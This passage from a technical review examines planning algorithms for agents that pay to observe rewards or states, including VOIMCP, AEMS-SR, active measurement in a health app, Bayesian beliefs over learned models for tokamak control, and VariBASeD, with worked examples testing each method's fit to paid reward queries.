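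A single β per teacher may also be too simple. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that one person can be more expert on some subjects than on others. A professor might judge theory papers well and benchmark papers badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that most work on choosing teachers assumes each teacher is equally expert on every subject, and describes choosing the comparison and the teacher together. ATS chooses only the teacher, so with three kinds of paper and random pairs, only a third of its queries compare application papers with benchmark papers, the comparison that matters most for choosing between ICLR and ICML.

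Because the model assumes that all teachers share a utility function, it can only treat disagreement as error. A teacher who disagrees with the others because their goals differ therefore gets a low β. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to ask some groups of people less often, and they suggest checking the estimates for demographic bias.

### What the search guarantees

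Freedman and colleagues say that, with enough simulations, ATS converges to the Bayes-optimal action because POMCPOW does. But Sunberg and Kochenderfer, who introduced POMCPOW, wrote that its theoretical properties "remain to be proven". In *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019) later proved convergence for a simpler, related algorithm that expands every branch of the tree, which makes it practical only for toy problems. Their proof supports POMCPOW's weighting of states but doesn't cover how it chooses which branches to explore. ATS may well converge on problems with few possible observations, but these papers don't prove it.

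Freedman and colleagues offer no guarantee for a fixed number of simulations and rely on their experiments. Those experiments used three arms, three items and three teachers, and restricted utilities and percentages to a limited set of values so the agent could update its belief exactly. The vaccine problem used a finer set of values and had five times as many hidden states as the conference problem.

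## Can planning with queries reach larger problems?

BAMCP++ fell behind First-N on the longer forks because its search tree grew with the problem while its number of simulations stayed fixed. Even the hardest of these forks had only ten states. Newer planners handle much larger problems by ignoring part of what the agent could observe, sharing work between similar futures, or using neural networks to represent the agent's beliefs. These planners were designed for other purposes, and none of the tests described below charged a fixed price for seeing a reward.

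### Ignoring observations to search deeper

In some POMDPs, a single action can lead to any of a million observations. A tree search needs a separate branch for each one, so it runs out of simulations after a few steps. Laouar and colleagues address this with *VOIMCP* (Value of Information Monte Carlo Planning), which gives the search two versions of every action. The "closed-loop" version branches on the observation as usual. The "open-loop" version always returns a null observation, so it has only one branch.

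Schulze and Evans doubled their actions in almost the same way, but in VOIMCP both versions earn the same reward. Observing is free, so a planner with unlimited computing time would have no reason to ignore an observation. VOIMCP does so only to keep the tree small. At each node h, it picks the action a with the highest score:

Open-loop: score = Q(h, a) + B(h, a)

Closed-loop: score = Q(h, a) − κ × |Q(h, a)| + B(h, a)

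B is an exploration bonus of the kind that Shah and colleagues used to fix UCT's convergence proof, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. Ignoring the bonus, the search branches on observations only if doing so looks better by more than a fraction κ of the action's value.

VOIMCP uses the penalty κ only to choose which branch to simulate next, and never subtracts it from the returns it averages. The query cost c is different. BAMCP++ subtracts it from the return of every simulation that queries, because the agent will actually incur that cost.

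Laouar and colleagues prove that planning by this rule loses at most

κ × R / (1 − γ) × (1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

in expected return, where R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor and d is the number of steps. With γ = 0.95, d = 20 and κ = 0.01, the bound is about 2.6 × R. The largest possible return over those 20 steps is about 12.8 × R, so a tolerance of 1% per decision could in the worst case cost a fifth of the maximum.

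If κ is fixed, the search's value estimate approaches the value of the best plan under this rule as the number of simulations n grows. At the best setting, the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If κ shrinks along with the exploration bonus, the estimate approaches the true optimal value at the same rate.

The paper tests VOIMCP on three standard problems. In Target Tracking, an agent follows a moving target on a 10×10 grid. In FieldVision RockSample, a robot collects valuable rocks and receives noisy readings of rock quality after every action. In Laser Tag, a robot chases a target on a 7×11 grid using noisy distance measurements. These measurements can take about 1.5 million combinations of values.

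VOIMCP had the highest average return on all three problems, with budgets of 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision and 1,000 trials per setting. It also built deeper trees than the other searches that used observations. On FieldVision RockSample, a planner that ignored every observation in its simulated futures beat ordinary tree search, so branching on noisy observations can use more simulations than the benefit justifies.

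On two of the three problems, a search with a bonus for uncertain observations did worse than the planner that ignored them. Laouar and colleagues explain that the bonus can favor observations unrelated to the task's rewards.

### What the penalty would do to paid queries

VOIMCP's shortcut would reduce branching much less in the problems Schulze and Evans studied than in Laser Tag. A query in those problems returns 0 or 1, so ignoring the answer replaces two branches with one, whereas in Laser Tag it can replace more than a million branches with one. The reduction would be larger if a judge gave scores out of 100 or wrote comments.

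The penalty could also stop the agent from making worthwhile queries. In the two-armed bandit with flat priors, ten pulls and c = 0.5, the best plan queries once and has an expected return of 5.25, compared with 5 for never querying. At κ = 0.05, the penalty on that plan is about 0.26, which is more than the 0.25 it gains, so the search would choose never to query. This κ is within the range of 0.01 to 0.2, where VOIMCP beat the other planners on all three of its test problems.

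A percentage also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If every reward in the bandit were 10 higher, the two plans would be worth 105.25 and 105, and a κ of just 0.0024 would rule out the query. Laouar and colleagues chose a percentage so that the same κ would work for large and small rewards, and it does. But adding a constant to every reward changes the planner's decisions, which it shouldn't.

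According to the paper, VOIMCP may keep choosing open-loop actions when information is valuable but the search estimates its value poorly. BAMCP, with its random rollouts, did this with paid queries even without a penalty. VOIMCP also used random rollouts in its tests, so it would probably need something like the learning rollouts of BAMCP++ to plan paid queries well. Shrinking κ during the search would reduce the added bias. This improved returns by at most 2.5%, 4.1% and 3.4% on the three test problems.

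### Paying to see the state

Other planners pay to observe the agent's state rather than its reward. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent needs to measure hidden rewards less often as its estimates of the average rewards improve. But measuring a hidden state can remain useful even when the agent knows exactly how its environment works, because the state can change at random after every action.

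*Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that can pay a fixed price before any action to learn its exact state. The paper's example is a battery-powered robot with a precise sensor that uses too much energy to leave on. The agent already knows the transition probabilities and rewards, so it is uncertain only about its current state.

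Allowing queries makes an ordinary search tree much larger. Suppose the robot could be in any of 20 states and has four actions, each followed by one of five observations. Without queries, expanding a node adds 4 × 5 = 20 new nodes. With queries, it adds another 20 for each of the 20 states that a query might reveal, for a total of 420.

Once the agent knows its state, however, its earlier history no longer matters. The planner, *AEMS-SR*, therefore links every request that reveals a given state to the same node. The search needs at most one such node per state and can reuse the work already done there.

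The resulting graph has loops because the agent may request the state, act, and later return to the same state. AEMS-SR keeps an upper and a lower bound on each node's value. At every step it expands the node that seems to contribute most to the gap between the bounds at the root. A loop creates infinitely many paths to a node, so the planner adds up their contributions by solving a set of linear equations. Given enough time, the planner gets as close to the optimal value as desired.

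Avalos and colleagues tested AEMS-SR on RobotDelivery, in which a robot collects packages from several corridors and earns 1 for each delivery. Its moves sometimes fail, its sensors mostly just count nearby walls, and a state request costs 0.1. New packages sometimes appear in a waiting area first, so a request made too early may have to be repeated. They also used Tag, in which the agent chases a moving opponent and a request costs 1. The table gives average discounted returns with one second of planning per action:

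| Problem | States | POMCP | AEMS (tree) | AEMS-SR (graph) | AEMS-SR with improved bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobotDelivery, 3 corridors | 133 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.50 | 2.03 |
| RobotDelivery, 5 corridors | 305 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 2.21 |
| RobotDelivery, 7 corridors | 541 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2.16 |
| Tag | 842 | −17.47 | −5.35 | −4.50 | −4.53 |

POMCP, the source of BAMCP's root sampling, left the room immediately in RobotDelivery, without making any requests or deliveries. Avalos and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of rewards. The behavior resembles BAMCP's failure to query, since a request is worth making only if the rest of the simulated future includes a successful delivery.

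AEMS-SR relies on bounds instead of rollouts. In one second on the smallest delivery problem, it expanded about 20,000 nodes, compared with 152 for the version that used a tree. With seven corridors, it also needed better bounds to do well. The last column gives its results when it stored the tighter bounds it had computed for known states and reused them in later searches.

More planning time did not always improve the return. On the smallest problem, with improved bounds, the return fell from 2.33 to 2.03 when planning time rose from 0.1 seconds to 1 second. The gap between the bounds shrank over the same increase, so tighter bounds do not guarantee better decisions.

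The most useful lesson for reward queries is that an upper bound has to include the option to pay. Avalos and colleagues give an example with two actions and two states, where the state is redrawn at every step with equal probability. The agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and −1 otherwise. A standard method puts the upper bound at 1 for the whole future, because it ignores the option to pay, without which the agent can only guess after the first step. But an agent that pays 0.1 every step to see the state always matches it and earns 0.9 per step, or 18 in total with a discount factor of 0.95.

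The same mistake is possible in a bandit. With two arms with flat priors, 40 pulls and c = 0.5, an agent that never queries has an expected return of 20, while one that queries once and then commits to an arm can expect 22.75. A planner that used 20 as an upper bound could discard the better plan. A safe upper bound is the expected return when every arm's true average is known, about 26.7.

Sharing nodes would help less with reward queries. A single query gives a noisy sample and usually leaves the agent uncertain. Even if every reward were fixed at 0 or 1, so that one query revealed it, each of the 15 state-action pairs in Schulze and Evans's random MDPs could independently have a reward that is unknown, known to be 0 or known to be 1. That allows 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, states of knowledge, whereas the largest delivery problem needs only 541 shared nodes.

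### When asking does harm later

A fixed price per query doesn't account for how being asked may change people's behavior. Gao and colleagues study measurements that have no immediate price but may reduce later rewards. In a health app, for example, frequent surveys can annoy users until they stop responding to the app's advice.

The gain from measuring then has two parts. The first is the benefit of knowing the state before the next action, which is never negative, for the same reason that a reward query's value never is. The second is the measurement's effect on the future, which can be negative and takes the place of the price c. The agent has to learn this effect from experience, which it does not have to do for c.

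The paper's method represents the belief with a set of *particles*, each of which is one possible history of the hidden state. A linear model predicts long-run reward from a summary of the particles, such as their mean and spread. The agent samples the model's weights from their posterior and picks the action with the highest predicted long-run reward, without searching a tree.

This learner's predictions depend on its belief, so it can value a measurement for the information it provides. Suppose a user is equally likely to be motivated or unmotivated, and a notification adds 1 to future reward if the user is motivated and subtracts 1 otherwise. Without a survey, sending the notification is worth 0 on average. With a survey, the agent can send it only to a motivated user, which is worth 0.5 on average. The method calculates this difference directly from its particles. Ordinary Q-learning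 does not account for it, just as it does not account for the value of a reward query.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, using simulations of 42 users built from real participants' data. Each day, the agent chose whether to send a walking suggestion and whether to send a survey. The reward was the user's commitment to being active, and the survey asked about the previous day's commitment.

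This is close to a reward query, but yesterday's commitment also affects how the user responds today, so part of the survey's value comes from knowing the user's current condition, which keeps changing.

When surveys did no harm, an agent that always sent them did best, with the new method close behind. The paper also tested two levels of harm. At one, the new method did significantly better than always or never asking, provided that the best notification decision depended enough on the user's commitment. At the other, never asking collected more reward over the whole test, though the new method's total was rising faster by the later stages. The paper's text and its description of the figure are inconsistent about which level was higher. The more plausible reading is that the new method, which chooses when to ask, did best at the milder level.

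The agent could also observe how often users exercised without prompting, which was indirect evidence of their commitment. When the simulation removed the link between the two, the agent that never asked did much worse. Reward queries should likewise be worth less when the agent can observe something that predicts the answer.

Gao and colleagues prove that an agent can learn small problems of this kind from a reasonable number of observations, which is not true of POMDPs in general. Their proof assumes that the reward depends only on things the agent always sees, so it doesn't cover hidden rewards.

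### Beliefs over a few learned models

Physical control problems have continuous states and actions, so the agent cannot keep a table of counts for every state and action. Chen and colleagues replace the table with several neural networks, each trained on the same stored experience to predict next states and rewards. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each network. These probabilities start equal, and the agent updates them by Bayes' rule after each step.

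This makes updates fast enough to perform inside the search tree. The planner must update there because its method of limiting branches rules out root sampling. The search results also train a separate policy network. After training, the agent can act using only that network, without searching.

The planner's convergence bound has one term that depends on the number of simulations and another, γ^d × ε, that depends on errors in the network that estimates values at the edge of the tree. Here d is the search depth and ε is the network's largest error. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of ten, about 90% of that error can remain however many simulations the planner runs.

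Chen and colleagues first tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks from a standard benchmark. Its average score was 80.25, compared with 76.50 for the next best method in the main comparison. They then used it to control a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The tokamak task had 28 state dimensions and 14 action dimensions, and its training data contained 725,270 transitions.

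Three tokamak tasks required the controller to follow target values for temperature, rotation and a third plasma measurement. The method the paper builds on treats all the learned models as equally reliable, and it averaged a return of −70.98. Adding belief updates raised the average to −28.03, and adding tree search as well raised it to −20.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning which models to trust. The search's contribution is less certain because each result used only three training runs and returns varied considerably between runs.

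The data in these tests included every reward, but an agent could also update the same belief with rewards it sees through paid queries. Suppose two models are equally probable, and an action has a 0.9 chance of earning a reward of 1 under the first model and a 0.3 chance under the second. If the agent takes the action, queries the reward and sees a 1, the first model's probability rises to 0.75.

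Another problem is that the planner subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward wherever its models disagree about future value. The penalty makes sense when the agent can't check its models against the real world, and returns fell on average when Chen and colleagues removed it. But a query is useful because the models disagree about rewards, so the penalty would steer the agent away from many of the actions most worth querying. Having only a short list of models also limits what the agent can learn from a query. If every model is wrong about a reward in the same way, an answer can't correct the agent's belief unless the agent retrains the models.

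### Learning how to update a belief

A neural network can also learn the belief update itself. *VariBASed* (De Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on many related tasks. The network processes the agent's history one step at a time and outputs a compact description of which task the agent probably faces.

The planner simulates several futures at once, called particles, and updates the belief within each one as it goes. After every step it gives more weight to particles with high rewards and promising next states, then copies the good ones and drops the bad ones. The policy network learns to imitate the first actions of the surviving particles, since those are the choices that look best.

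The tests were small. In a gridworld, the agent had six episodes of ten steps each to find a hidden goal and return to it. Results clearly improved when de Vries and colleagues increased the planning budget from 8 particles looking one step ahead to 32 particles looking four steps ahead. In the other test, the agent had 20 attempts to find inputs that gave an unknown function a high value. More particles made the results slightly worse, perhaps because planning with fewer particles was noisier and led the agent to try a wider range of inputs.

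The comparison method failed to learn either task, possibly because it was poorly tuned, so the experiments don't show how VariBASeD compares with a good alternative. De Vries and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

The agent saw its rewards for free in both tests. With paid queries, a planner that looks four steps ahead would depend heavily on its value network. In the bandit with Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors, a query at c = 0.5 needs four later pulls to earn back its cost, but only three remain in the simulation after a query on the first step. The planner would value the query enough only if the network had learned that a better-informed agent earns more after the simulation ends.

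Unseen rewards would also cause a problem, because the planner weights each particle by the exponential of its reward, which favors noisy rewards over certain ones with the same average. For example, a reward that is always 0.5 gets a weight of about 1.65, while a normally distributed reward with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 gets an average weight of about 2.72. De Vries and colleagues avoid this by using the predicted average reward in the weights.

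Training the value network could bring back BAMCP's vicious circle, because a new agent rarely queries and rarely uses the answer well when it does. But VariBASeD trains on simulated tasks, where the programmer knows every reward. The programmer could require some queries early in training and include rewards the agent didn't see when calculating each return. The network would then have examples of queries that were worth their price.
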